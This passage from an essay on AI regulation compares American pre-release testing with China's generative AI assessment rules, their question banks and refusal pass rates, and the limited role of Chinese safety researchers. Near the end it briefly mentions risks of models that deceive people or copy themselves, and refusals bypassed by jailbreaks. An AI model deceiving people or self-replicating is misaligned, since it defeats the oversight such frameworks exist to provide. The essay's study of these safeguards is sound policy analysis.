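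Claim B therefore holds for this order mainly as a claim about timing. Safety researchers and the companies they influenced had built a system of pre-release testing by the time officials needed one. Without their work, Mythos might have reached the public before anyone had measured its abilities, but the NSA would still have paid attention to a model that could break into every major operating system.

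### China's test for public services

China's rules come instead from the regulation of online content. In 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates that content, required security assessments of internet services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". These included forums, chat groups and live streaming, through which people could spread opinions or organise. The assessments covered, among other things, how a company checked users' identities and removed illegal content.

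In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the regulator published draft rules that would have required every company to undergo this kind of assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public. The final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, narrowed the requirement to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice includes ordinary chatbots.

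This trigger depends on what a service does in society and who can use it, not on training compute or the model's skill at any dangerous task. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a model that excels at hacking and use it internally without an assessment under these rules.

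A company must assess a covered service, or hire someone else to do so, and file the results with the regulator's provincial office. Officials can test the model with their own questions before they register the service. By March 2025 they had registered 346 generative AI services.

### Question banks and pass rates

The measures do not define a passing score, but a February 2024 technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, does. A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to prepare their filings.

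It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the political system or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers that are too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine. A company needs three banks of questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample tested | Required result |
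|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

With the minimum sample sizes, a model can give up to 100 unacceptable answers to the general questions. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and can refuse no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The last requirement stops a company from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. Some permitted questions cover China's political system, history and culture, so the model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

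A Chinese company can calculate its score before it files, whereas an American developer may not know the NSA's threshold. But the Chinese company also writes its own question banks and can make them easy. Companies covered by California's SB 53 have similar freedom, although Chinese officials can check a company's result with their own questions.

### Conduct and capability

The Chinese test measures what a model says when someone asks it a question, while a capability evaluation measures what the model could do for a person determined to misuse it. Filters and refusal training help a model pass the Chinese test, so a company wants them to work as well as possible, whereas testers measuring capability would remove them.

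A chatbot that knows how to make a nerve agent but refuses every question about it can pass the Chinese test, though it would exceed a capability threshold for chemical weapons. A weaker chatbot that knows no chemistry but criticises the Communist Party when asked would probably fail the Chinese test and stay below that threshold. Both models in the earlier examples would need a Chinese assessment if their developers offered them as public chatbots, and the small model's hacking skill would matter only if it showed in its answers.

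A conduct test can still prevent some dangerous uses, since a model that reliably refuses to write malicious software is less useful to most criminals, at least until someone finds a jailbreak. Some of the questions would also fit in a Western company's tests for discriminatory or violent content. But the regulator was mainly concerned with what the public would read, which explains why the rules apply to public services and exempt internal ones.

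### The role of Chinese safety researchers

Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk had little visible influence on the 2023 measures. The trigger came almost word for word from the 2018 rules on internet services, and the first draft appeared a month before Shevlane and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Legal scholars and companies commented on the draft, and the final version was more lenient towards developers.

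The safety community's concerns appear more clearly in later documents. The February 2024 technical document included an instruction for companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it had no question bank or pass rate for these abilities. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (September 2025) discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons, but it is guidance, and following it is not a condition for launching a service.

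The closest Chinese equivalent to the Western companies' capability thresholds came from safety researchers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. It covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI self-replication.

China's measures therefore count against a broad version of claim B. Content regulators made public access to an AI model depend on a test, and the legal basis for this predates the safety community's work on evaluations. Their test has more force than the American one because a company must pass it before launching. The measures are not evidence that officials outside the community would have tested for dangerous capabilities. When tests for those capabilities appeared in China, they had been written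 by researchers who shared the Western safety community's concerns.
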